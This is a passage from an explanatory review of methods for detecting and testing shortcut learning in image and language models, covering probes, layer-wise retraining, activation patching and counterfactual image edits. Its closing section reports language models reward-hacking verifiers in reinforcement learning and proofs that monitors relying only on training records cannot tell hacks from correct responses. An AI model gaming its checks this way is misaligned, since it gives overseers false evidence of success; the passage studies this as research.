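The layer where a shortcut first appears also doesn't show how strongly the network relies on it. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh measured reliance as the share of sick patients the network detects with the shortcut present minus the share it detects without it. When the shortcut correlated perfectly with disease in training, this gap was 1.00 for the noise and the fixed square and 0.99 for the randomly placed square. The networks detected nearly every sick patient with the shortcut and almost none without it, whichever layer it first appeared in.

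The shortcuts differed when the correlation was weaker. At a prevalence of 75%, the gap was 0.45 for noise, 0.39 for the fixed square and 0.20 for the randomly placed one. This fits the earlier finding that reliance varies with visual complexity, since a square is harder to recognise when its position changes. However, some of the gap for noise has another cause, because even a network trained on the original images had a gap of 0.13 when tested with noise.

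### Probes on shortcuts that nobody planted

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to real X-ray shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They left its ResNet-50 image encoder unchanged and fitted 17 probes to it, one after each of the 16 building blocks and one at the end.

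For pneumothorax in the NIH collection, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth block and then rose. Pedersen and colleagues see this as consistent with a shortcut based on chest drains, which are localised like the planted squares. But confidence rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for pneumothorax patients whether or not they had drains, and the larger difference was between sick and healthy patients. A network that recognises the disease itself in its late layers could produce the same curves. The final probe's AUC was only slightly higher for images with drains (0.840) than for images without (0.812).

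For pneumothorax in PadChest, a Spanish collection, confidence already rose at the third block. This fits Pedersen and colleagues' expectation that differences between X-ray machines would act like diffuse noise. But the evidence is very weak, because the test set contained only four pneumothorax images from one of the two machines. That machine's images also had a letter "R" in the corner, which is a localised mark. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from the curves which kind of shortcut is involved.

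Label errors add to the uncertainty. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five NIH images in which an automatic method had found no drain, and three did contain one. A more basic problem is that no version of MedCLIP had been trained without the suspected shortcuts, so nobody knows what its confidence curves would look like without them.

### Whether to intervene at intermediate layers

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh also used their probes to prevent shortcuts. They trained a teacher network on a clean fifth of the images, then trained a student on the rest, which contained the planted shortcut. The student had to predict the labels while also matching the teacher's probes:

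student's loss = cross-entropy on the labels + sum of the KL divergences between the student's and teacher's predictions

Here the KL divergence compares the student's and teacher's predictions for one image, not two distributions of depth. For example, if the student's probe at some layer gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.95 and the teacher's gives it 0.6, that layer adds 0.48 bits to the loss. The penalty discourages confident student predictions at layers where the teacher's predictions are still uncertain.

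The table shows results on CheXpert images that contained the shortcut equally often in both classes. During training, the shortcut was perfectly correlated with the disease. A smaller gap in detection rates and a higher AUC are better.

| Training of the student | Gap, noise | Gap, fixed square | Gap, random square | AUC, noise | AUC, fixed square | AUC, random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
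| Labels only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Teacher at the output only | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Teacher at the output and 5 intermediate layers | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Teacher at the output and 17 intermediate layers | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Matching the teacher at intermediate layers worked much better than matching only its output. A student trained to match only the output can still use the shortcut in its earlier layers.

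However, this does not show that one should intervene at the layers where the shortcut appears. In the version with five layers, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh picked the layers at random in every epoch, separately for the student and the teacher, and this did about as well as using all 17. They did not test whether early layers work best against noise or late layers against squares, as one would expect if the location mattered.

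The penalty's strength also differs between the rows. Every layer adds a term with the same weight, so a student that matches five intermediate layers and the output has six terms to minimise, while a student that matches only the output has one. Giving the output-only student's term six times the weight would have shown how much of the benefit came from intervening at intermediate layers and how much from a stronger penalty.

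Another version had no teacher, and the student was trained to keep its intermediate predictions close to 50:50. For the fixed square, this reduced the gap from 1.00 to 0.11, nearly as much as the teacher did, but the AUC was 0.68 instead of 0.75. Preventing the intermediate layers from becoming confident was therefore enough to remove most of the reliance on this shortcut, and the teacher's main additional benefit was helping the student learn to recognize the disease.

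### Separating encoding from forgetting

Probes show what a layer contains, but not how much it contributes to the network's errors. To measure this, Tsoy and Konstantinov (*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*) trained networks in which some layers learned from clean data and others from skewed data containing a shortcut. The spurious feature gives no information about the label in the clean data, but almost always agrees with it in the skewed data.

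Simply joining the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another would not work, because the late layers would receive representations they had never learned to read. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train a clean network and a hybrid side by side:

1. Start both networks with the same weights, and decide which blocks of layers they will share.
2. Take a batch of clean images and make a skewed version of it.
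3. Update the hybrid on the skewed batch and the clean network on the clean batch.
4. Copy the shared blocks from the clean network into the hybrid.
5. Repeat the last three steps until the end of training.

The hybrid's other blocks therefore learn from skewed images while gradually adapting to the clean blocks around them. Swapping the clean and skewed data gives the opposite hybrid. All the networks then classify the same clean test images. The error rates below are invented.

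| Early blocks learn from | Late blocks learn from | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 4% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 24% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | 9% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | 6% |

The skew adds 20 percentage points of error. Spurious feature encoding is the part of this error that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data and the late blocks still learn from skewed data. It accounts for 24 − 9 = 15 points, or 75% of the added error. Core feature forgetting is the added error that remains when only the early blocks learn from skewed data, which is 6 − 4 = 2 points, or 10%.

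Encoding and forgetting do not have to add up to 100%, because they come from two separate ways of dividing the same 20 points:

20 = 15 (encoding by the early blocks) + 5 (failure of the late blocks to use the core feature)

20 = 2 (forgetting by the early blocks) + 18 (amplification of the spurious feature by the late blocks)

In this example, the early blocks provide most of what the late blocks need to learn the shortcut. They also keep nearly all the information needed to classify the images correctly, since late blocks trained on clean data make few errors. Both quantities are differences in error rates, so "encoding" and "forgetting" are interpretations of those differences, which don't directly measure what a layer represents.

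### No single block accounts for the shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov studied three convolutional image networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T) and one small image transformer (DeiT-Ti). They divided each network into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5. Block 0 is the first convolution, and block 5 is the final linear layer, which computes class scores from the last representation. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet.

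The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of CIFAR-10 with a handwritten digit in the corner of each image. In the most skewed version, the researchers replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with ones in which the shortcut matched the label. ResNet-18's error on clean test images rose from 2.1% to 18.2% on Waterbirds, from 5.9% to 19.4% on CelebA and from 4.3% to 25.3% on CIFAR-10 with clearly visible digits.

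The first tests changed the training data for one block at a time. When one block of ResNet-18 learned from clean CIFAR-10 images and the other five from skewed ones, the added error fell by up to 66%, depending on the block. The six reductions sum to 144% because several blocks can each interrupt the same shortcut. In the opposite test, with one skewed block and five clean ones, the increases sum to only 11% of the original added error, as the clean blocks compensated for almost any single skewed block.

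Training one block on clean data can increase the error. In VGG-11 on CelebA, the error rose from 21.3% when all blocks learned from skewed data to 32.5% when block 4 learned from clean data. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that block 4 was badly suited to carrying the spurious feature, so the other blocks mixed that feature with the core feature and damaged both. Adding up separate scores for each block is therefore misleading.

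To account for these interactions, they changed the blocks cumulatively, starting at the input. The table shows the share of the added error that each additional block of ResNet-18 contributed.

| Measure and dataset | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
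| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7% | −3.2% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 64.5% | 6.2% |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |
| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 80.2% |

The final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. Encoding happened earlier and was more spread out.

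"Earlier" is relative here, since the first three blocks accounted for more than half of the encoding in only two of the twelve combinations, both with the transformer. On CelebA, block 4 alone accounted for about 60% of the encoding in every network. This fits the link that Boland and colleagues found between complexity and depth, since gender may require more processing than a digit in the corner.

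### What changes the location

The dataset and architecture together explained 84% of the variation in where encoding took place. The optimiser and how often the shortcut agreed with the label were the most important factors in where forgetting took place, together explaining 57% of the variation. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, for instance, the final layer accounted for 64% of the forgetting when the shortcut was less common and 81% when it was more common.

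Pre-training also affects which layers encode the shortcut. Block 0 accounted for 1% of the encoding of the CIFAR-10 digits in the fine-tuned transformer, but 24% when the same network started from random weights. A pre-trained first layer already provides general-purpose features, so it may need to change little to pass the digit on. Among networks trained from random weights, forgetting also depended mainly on the dataset and architecture rather than the optimiser and the frequency of the shortcut.

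Marks that look much the same can affect different layers depending on how they relate to the labels, so visual complexity alone is not enough to predict which layers a shortcut will affect. In an earlier workshop study, *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) added patches to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The patches had more impact on deeper layers when they appeared on every image of a class rather than only some, and when they were specific to one class.

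### Why an early peak does not show which weights to repair

The early peaks that Murali and colleagues found in X-ray networks show where a probe can already predict the label. An early layer can make a spurious feature readable without losing the core feature, so a peak is not enough evidence that the layer is faulty and needs retraining. A separate test is needed to determine whether the later layers use what the probe reads.

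When the final layer of a ResNet-18 learns Waterbirds from clean data and the layers below learn from skewed data, two-thirds of the added error disappears, lowering the error rate from 18.2% to about 7%. When only the final layer learns from skewed data, the error is about 2%, nearly the same as for a fully clean network. The final layer hardly learns the background shortcut unless the layers below have learned to supply it. Training either part on clean data therefore reduces the error, so neither result identifies a single place where the shortcut is stored.

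These figures come from networks whose parts trained side by side, so they don't measure exactly how well a finished network could be repaired. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested more practical interventions by retraining three of the architectures on skewed data with different settings for one block or two neighbouring ones. They raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of 3, or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) by a factor of 10. In another test, they froze every block except one.

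Tsoy and Konstantinov then used encoding and forgetting scores to predict how much each intervention would help. The full regression, which also included the block's position, explained 54% of the variation in results for lower learning rates, 36% for higher ones and 32% for freezing. For weight decay, it explained at most 7%, and the scores had no significant predictive value. Even this careful measurement of location only partly predicts how much an intervention will help, and they recommend choosing interventions separately for each dataset and architecture.

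Like the comparison of mean prediction depths, all these methods need a clean reference. Distillation needs clean data to train the teacher, though perhaps not much, since a teacher trained on 56 skin images substantially reduced the student's reliance on planted shortcuts.

Measuring encoding and forgetting is harder because it requires a clean and a skewed version of the whole training set. For bird images, researchers can easily make both by pasting the birds onto different backgrounds. For chest X-rays, a hospital would need either enough images to assemble a set in which drains and pneumothorax aren't correlated, or a reliable way to add and remove drains without changing the signs of the disease.

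## Testing whether the network uses the shortcut that a layer reveals

If a probe can detect chest drains from a layer, the layer contains information about drains, but the diagnosis may not depend on them. Using probe results to infer what the network relies on can go wrong in both directions, as two hypothetical networks for Waterbirds show.

In one network, a layer summarises each photograph in two numbers. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. A linear probe on this layer can read the background perfectly, but the final layer multiplies the second number by zero, so changing that number never changes the network's answer.

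In the other network, the layer spreads the background over two numbers, *u* and *v*, and the answer depends entirely on the background.

| *u* | *v* | Background | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Water | Waterbird |
| −1 | −1 | Water | Waterbird |
| +1 | −1 | Land | Landbird |
| −1 | +1 | Land | Landbird |

If the four rows are equally common, *u* and *v* both average zero for each background. The best a linear probe trained with cross-entropy can then do is give every photograph a 50% chance of showing water. The next layer can still compute the product *uv*, and reversing the sign of *u* would change every answer.

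A nearest-neighbour probe would detect the background here, because photographs with the same pair of signs lie close together. But it could miss a background stored in one small number among hundreds of larger ones, even though a later layer might amplify that number. A more powerful probe would miss less, but it might also compute something that the network never computes.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode behaviour from brain activity. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives formal counterexamples in both directions. In one, a brain signal affects a person's response only through a second signal. Adding the first signal to a decoder that already has the second does not improve its predictions, so the first looks irrelevant even though it is a cause of the response.

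### Both errors in one trained network

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found both errors in a twelve-layer vision transformer that had learned to count up to ten black shapes with 100% accuracy. The transformer keeps one vector, called a token, for each patch of the image, and makes its prediction from an additional class token.

They compared probes with activation patching, which copies part of a representation from one run of the network into another and then runs the later layers. Suppose one image contains shapes A and B and another contains only A. Copying A's token from the first run into the second at a middle layer changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though linear probes predicted the count poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on these tokens, but copying them no longer changed the answer.

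Part of this follows from the architecture, because the other tokens cannot affect the prediction after the last layer. The results also come from one network and 20 pairs of images. With three or four shapes, copying tokens moved the count in the right direction but often not to the correct total.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the information easiest to read from a layer was also a poor guide to what drove the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) identified the direction in layer 8 that most affected the model's output. This direction distinguished two kinds of reasoning problem with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5% and a probe on the whole representation reached 100%.

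### Debiased text models that reveal more of the bias

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that debiasing a network usually made the spurious feature easier to extract from its representations instead of removing it. A probe for the feature therefore can't be relied on to confirm that debiasing worked.

They trained BERT on MultiNLI and two other collections of sentence pairs, both in the ordinary way and with methods that use a weaker, biased model to discourage reliance on spurious features. They then trained linear probes to predict a spurious feature, instead of the label, from BERT's summary vector for each pair. For example, one probe predicted whether the first sentence contained every word of the second, and another whether the second contained a negative word such as "nobody". Half the examples in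 each probing dataset had the feature.

Accuracy does not show how easily a probe learns a feature, so they also measured compression, which is how much the probe reduces the number of bits needed to send its labels to someone who already has the representations. Without a probe, each yes-or-no label takes one bit. With a probe, the sender can send the labels in batches, retraining the probe after each batch and using it to predict the next. Labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly then take much less than one bit each.

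compression = bits needed without the probe ÷ bits needed with the probe

A compression of 4 means that each label takes an average of 0.25 bits to encode. The table shows the results for word overlap in MultiNLI. The last column gives accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap is misleading.

| Version of BERT | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on misleading HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
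| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary training on MultiNLI | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Eight debiased versions | 3.6 to 4.9 | 90.9% to 93.6% | 53.2% to 75.3% |

All eight debiased versions did better on the misleading pairs, and word overlap was easier to extract from all eight. Strengthening one debiasing method increased the compression further. This method raises the weight that Utama and colleagues used, 1 − *p*, to a power *γ*, where *p* is the probability the biased model gives the correct label. If *p* is 0.8, raising *γ* from 1 to 4 reduces the weight from 0.2 to 0.0016.

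Compression correlated positively with the improvement on misleading examples in six of seven combinations of dataset and spurious feature (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively in the other (−0.26), but each correlation was based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, one of the other collections, two debiased versions had lower compression than ordinary BERT but still did better on HANS.

A network may need to represent word overlap to discount it, though Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this. Their results do show that a probe can detect a spurious feature more easily in a network that relies on it less, so someone who used the probe to choose between the ordinary and debiased models would often choose the wrong one.

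### Cues that spread beyond their original location

Changing a representation tests more directly than reading it whether the network uses a shortcut, but the result depends on where one makes the change. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied how far into a network a visual cue can still be removed. They ran a trained network on an image and on a copy with the cue, such as the background in Waterbirds, removed. At each layer, they replaced the representation at the cue's location with the one from the copy, then ran the remaining layers.

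They calculated two quantities. Locality is the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's original location. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes:

withdrawability = (original score − score after replacement) ÷ (original score − score without the cue)

The score here is the network's output for the class it originally predicted. Suppose the score is 6 with the cue and 2 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 3, withdrawability is 0.75. If replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 5.6, withdrawability is 0.1. Neither the score nor withdrawability measures whether a probe can decode the cue.

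Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In 80% to 89% of cases, locality fell before withdrawability did. At that point, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread through the representation, but replacing the original location could still undo much of the cue's effect. In 86% to 93% of cases, withdrawability fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three tested layers, typically starting 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

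The cue still affected the prediction after this point, but through other parts of the representation. A replacement that has no effect at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the cue. In the transformer, the replacement never included the class token, so it would inevitably stop working once the information had reached that token. Wang and Lu also kept only images where removing the cue lowered the score by at least 0.5, so the percentages do not measure how often networks use such cues.

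### Irrelevant details in physics problems

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) looked for a similar gap between prediction and cause in language models. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in a detail that cannot affect the answer. In one family, the task is to find an object's kinetic energy, and the versions differ only in the floor area given for the laboratory, which ranges from 10 to 80 square metres. They used a computer algebra system to check that the answer stays the same.

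A model counted as sensitive to a family if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5 (a drop of 0.5 divides the probability by about 1.65). A model could be sensitive even if it answered every version correctly. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to 70 of the 140 families in the main test, and Llama 3.1 8B to 32.

A linear probe on layer 18 of Qwen's 28 layers predicted which families Qwen was sensitive to, with an AUC of 0.760. A second probe, trained to tell which value of the detail a prompt contained, scored only 0.532, close to chance. Qwen may be using information that a linear probe cannot read, but the second probe might also have failed because the details varied too much between families for a single probe.

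Reading the layer also added little information beyond the model's output. A classifier using only the model's uncertainty about the next token had an AUC of 0.727, and the difference between it and the classifier that read the layer was not statistically significant.

To look for a cause, Mishra and colleagues disabled four of layer 16's attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. They then measured what fraction of the drop in log-probability this removed in 20 families to which Qwen was strongly sensitive, where 1 means that the drop disappeared.

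| Intervention | Average share of the drop removed |
|---|---|
| Disabling the four heads | 1.870 |
| Random changes of equal size | 0.021 |
| Disabling heads at another layer | 0.374 |
| Inserting activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |
| Inserting activations from a family to which Qwen is not sensitive | 0.590 |

The first result is too large to be a clean repair, because a value above 1 means the irrelevant change now made Qwen more confident. Capping each family's value at 1 gives an average of 0.969. Accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model.

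The probe was much less informative about the cause. Qwen was not sensitive to some families, and adding the probe's direction to their representations made it sensitive to only 37% of them, even at twice the probe's own scale. The probe also worked best at layer 18, two layers after the heads that mattered. Disabling heads had no reliable effect in Llama or in a DeepSeek reasoning model, so the causal result applies only to Qwen.

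### When the probe takes a shortcut

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can also learn a shortcut. In the Waterbirds training set, a probe trained to predict the background could be right 95% of the time by recognising the bird instead. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *ICON Decomposition*, noting that methods that test one concept at a time also flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with each other. Training and testing the probe on Waterbirds images with equal numbers of each bird on each background would remove this shortcut.

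Even when the labels are balanced, a probe can be accurate by using a shortcut of its own. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on vision-language models that answered questions about diagrams of labelled, coloured shapes joined by arrows. One probe was trained to predict the colour of shape A from the representation of an image patch. On some patches it was 100% accurate because it predicted the colour in the patch without identifying which shape was A.

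They solved this by adding an equal number of diagrams without a shape A and labelling them with a dummy class, "not present". A probe that predicts the colour of any shape in the diagram is wrong on all of these, so to do well a probe has to detect whether A is present before predicting a colour.

Even the corrected probes did not show what information the model used. To test this, Yoshida and colleagues replaced the representations at positions where a probe did better than chance with an average representation, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random positions. At the last layer they tested in Qwen3-VL 8B's image encoder, replacing the positions from which a probe could predict a shape's form lowered accuracy on questions about it by 55.7 points more than replacing random positions did. Near the end of the language model, the difference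 was zero, although the probes could still predict the form from the image positions there.

The random comparison can also fail. When the question was how many arrows the diagram contained, the probe did better than chance at nearly every position, so both replacements changed the same positions and the difference was again zero. Replacing only the half of the positions where the probe was most accurate produced a drop of 15 to 22 points at every tested layer except the last.

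Other controls test whether a pattern across layers comes from the method used to read the layers. In *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models*, Asiimwe, Yang and colleagues (2026) used two such controls on image generators rather than classifiers. When they applied a generator's own output layer to its intermediate representations, the resulting images gradually approached the final one from layer to layer.

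This pattern could have been an artefact of the output layer, so they trained a separate linear readout on only the final representation, froze it, and applied it to the earlier layers. It produced almost the same curve. With a frozen readout that had random weights, the output stayed far from its final value until the last few layers. The pattern therefore does not depend on one particular output layer, but not every linear readout would produce it. Freezing the readout also prevents it from learning a new task at each layer. But neither control shows that the later layers use the information.

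### Changing the shortcut in the image

The most direct test is to change the suspected feature in the input and see whether the output changes. This tests the network as it was trained, unlike retraining blocks on clean data.

Images with and without the suspected feature may differ in other ways, so comparing accuracy on the two groups is not enough to tell whether the network uses that feature. For instance, if pacemakers usually appear in X-rays that also have text markers, a difference in accuracy could be due to either one. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) address this in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* by making a counterfactual version of each image, with the suspected feature added or removed and everything else ideally unchanged.

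Their method, FastDiME, needs a classifier that recognises the feature and a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. To remove a pacemaker, the method works as follows:

1. Add noise to the X-ray, but not enough to destroy it.
2. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, push the image towards what the pacemaker classifier recognises as "no pacemaker", while penalising differences from the original.
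3. In the later steps, find the region that has changed most and restore the original image everywhere else.
4. Give the original and the edited X-ray to the network under test, and record the difference in the predicted probability of disease.

To check that the test measures reliance, Weng and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on datasets in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the images with the target label also had the suspected shortcut feature. At 50%, the feature and the label were unrelated. The table shows the average absolute change in predicted probability on balanced test images after FastDiME added or removed the feature.

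| Task and dataset | Suspected shortcut | 50% in training | 75% in training | 100% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, CheXpert | Pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Pneumothorax, NIH | Chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ISIC | Ruler marks | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Age, CelebA | Smile | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The change grew with the correlation in all four tasks. Accuracy on balanced test images gave independent evidence that reliance on the shortcut had increased. For enlarged hearts, as the correlation rose from 50% to 100%, the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.58 on balanced images but rose from 0.72 to 0.98 on test images with the same correlation as the training set. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also found that reliance on backgrounds and colours increased with their correlation in training, using images where it controlled the foreground and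 the shortcut separately.

The direction of the change is more informative than its absolute size, which was not zero even after balanced training. A single absolute value such as 0.12 is therefore not enough to detect a shortcut. In the network trained with 100% correlation, removing pacemakers lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by an average of 0.40, and adding them raised it by 0.26. After balanced training, the average changes were 0.01 and 0.02. Individual predictions still changed, but some rose and others fell, as one would expect from small imperfections in the edited images.

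The test can also underestimate reliance if the edit fails. In the network trained on data where chest drains correlated perfectly with pneumothorax, adding drains raised the predicted probability of pneumothorax by 0.22, but removing them lowered it by only 0.04. FastDiME may have left traces of the drains in the image. In a separate evaluation, the edits changed the confidence of the classifier that recognises the feature by an average of only 0.22 for drains, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers.

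The opposite error occurs if the edit also changes signs of the disease. An image generator can learn the same correlation as the network under test, so adding a pacemaker might also enlarge the heart. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease and by restricting the region that could change. But they found that removing a smile still changed other parts of the face in some CelebA portraits.

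### Why the test needs a named suspect

Prediction depth and early readouts require only the training images and their labels. The tests described here for whether a network uses a particular shortcut all require someone to name that shortcut first. FastDiME also needs images labelled for the suspected feature to train its classifier to recognise it, but it does not need diagnoses for the images it edits. Wang and Lu needed a mask showing where the cue was and a matching image without the cue.

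Monitoring during training can help identify a possible shortcut. For example, if an early peak in prediction depth leads someone to inspect the images and notice chest drains, they can edit the drains to test whether the network uses them. *Representation Is Not Reliance* automates part of this search by extracting visual concepts from a network that has learned a shortcut and treating them as candidates for causal tests.

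Computing time need not be a serious obstacle. FastDiME edited 1,000 small CelebA portraits in 46 minutes on one graphics processor, while the earlier method it is based on took more than 12 hours. Diffuse shortcuts such as scanner differences are harder to deal with, because an edit that removes them from the whole image may also change the signs of disease in the lungs.

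## How the assumptions change in reinforcement learning

Researchers designed error lists, prediction depth and early readouts for supervised training. These methods rely on five assumptions: every example has a correct label, the dataset stays fixed, each prediction settles at one layer, the shortcut is in the inputs from the start, and networks learn easy features first. Language models also learn by reinforcement learning, where all five can fail.

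### Rewards from a verifier

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, such as a maths problem or a programming task. The verifier is an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a known solution or running a program against tests. Responses that pass get a reward of 1, and those that fail get 0. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely.

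A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), weights each response by its advantage over the other responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Each passing response has an advantage of 1.62 if two of eight pass and 0.54 if six pass, so a success counts three times as much when only two pass.

Reward hacking becomes possible when the verifier accepts responses that fail to do the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the trains that go east. A verifier that checks only whether the answer gives the correct direction for each train accepts both the rule and the list.

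Helff and colleagues then trained two identical models with different verifiers. The lenient verifier checked only the directions, while the strict one renamed the trains before checking the answer, so that a list of names would fail. With the lenient verifier, a gap between the reward and the score on the strict check appeared midway through training and kept widening. The gap stayed near zero with the strict verifier.

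Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide responses into three groups. Correct responses do the task and pass the verifier, hacked responses pass without doing the task, and rejected responses fail. The paper assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, which gives

average reward = share of correct responses + share of hacked responses

The average reward can therefore rise while correctness falls. In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

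### A reward instead of a correct label

JTT can find waterbirds on land because the network's prediction disagrees with the label. In reinforcement learning, a hacked response gets the same reward as a correct one, so a list of low-reward responses contains failed attempts but no hacks. SPARE's clusters and early readouts have the same problem because the only label available is "accepted" or "rejected", and training a readout on that label does not train it to separate hacked responses from correct ones.

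Moya and colleagues prove that keeping a more detailed record of training does not solve this. Their record contains every prompt, response and reward, as well as the model's weights, probabilities and gradients. They compare a case where every accepted response is correct with one where some are hacks, keeping the verifier, the starting weights and all random choices the same. Both runs start with the same response to the same prompt, and the verifier gives it the same reward, which leads to the same update and the same next response. The two records therefore stay identical, and a monitor that uses only the record raises the alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

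Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to identify them, because swapping the labels "hack" and "correct" on every response leaves the record unchanged. A monitor's guess about any accepted response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its error rate is at least 50% under one of them.

For example, suppose a model can give only two responses to a programming prompt. It gives response A 70% of the time and response B 30% of the time, and both pass the tests.

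| Which responses are correct | Reward for A | Reward for B | Correct responses | Is there hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 100% | No |
| Only A | 1 | 1 | 70% | Yes |
| Only B | 1 | 1 | 30% | Yes |

A monitor that raises the alarm 80% of the time when there is hacking also raises it 80% of the time when there is none. If it flags B as the hack, it is right when only A is correct and wrong when only B is correct.

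The record is not a reliable basis for a correction either. Suppose the model gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, and a penalty pulls it towards a reference model that gives them equally often. The share of correct responses falls from 70% towards 50% if only A is correct, but rises from 30% towards 50% if only B is correct. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct responses.

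These proofs show that no monitor is guaranteed to work under every possible labelling, but one may still work on a particular task. Someone who reads the two programs may see that only A does what the prompt asked, because they know enough about the task to rule out some of the labellings. Audits also rule out labellings, by revealing whether a sampled response is really correct. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted responses in the digit task and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of test responses were correct.

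### Whether supervised data avoid the problem

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves with a similar argument that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify a shortcut in supervised training either. It illustrates this with two datasets of coloured digits. Shape is the core feature and colour the spurious one in the first dataset, and the roles are reversed in the second. In both training sets, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, and each combination of shape, colour and label is as frequent in one set as in the other. In the test images, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

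They tested two methods that try to find the core feature from inputs and labels alone. Learning from failures gives more weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) uses a reference model to divide the data into groups, then looks for a rule that works in all of them. For comparison, invariant risk minimisation looks for such a rule using the true groups, which differ in how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. The table shows test accuracy.

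| Method | Uses the true groups | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without the true groups did badly on one of the datasets. Environment inference did well when colour was the spurious feature and its reference model relied on it, but failed when colour was the core feature. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* acknowledges that the method needs either prior knowledge of the spurious feature or a reference model that extracts it.

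The same reasoning applies to supervised learning when a spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the label, although neither Moya and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues compare it with reinforcement learning in this way. For the images in which either the digit or the vehicle is enough to determine the label, the training data and everything one could record during training are the same whether the intended task is to recognise digits or vehicles. Prediction depth and learning speed therefore cannot show which feature is the shortcut.

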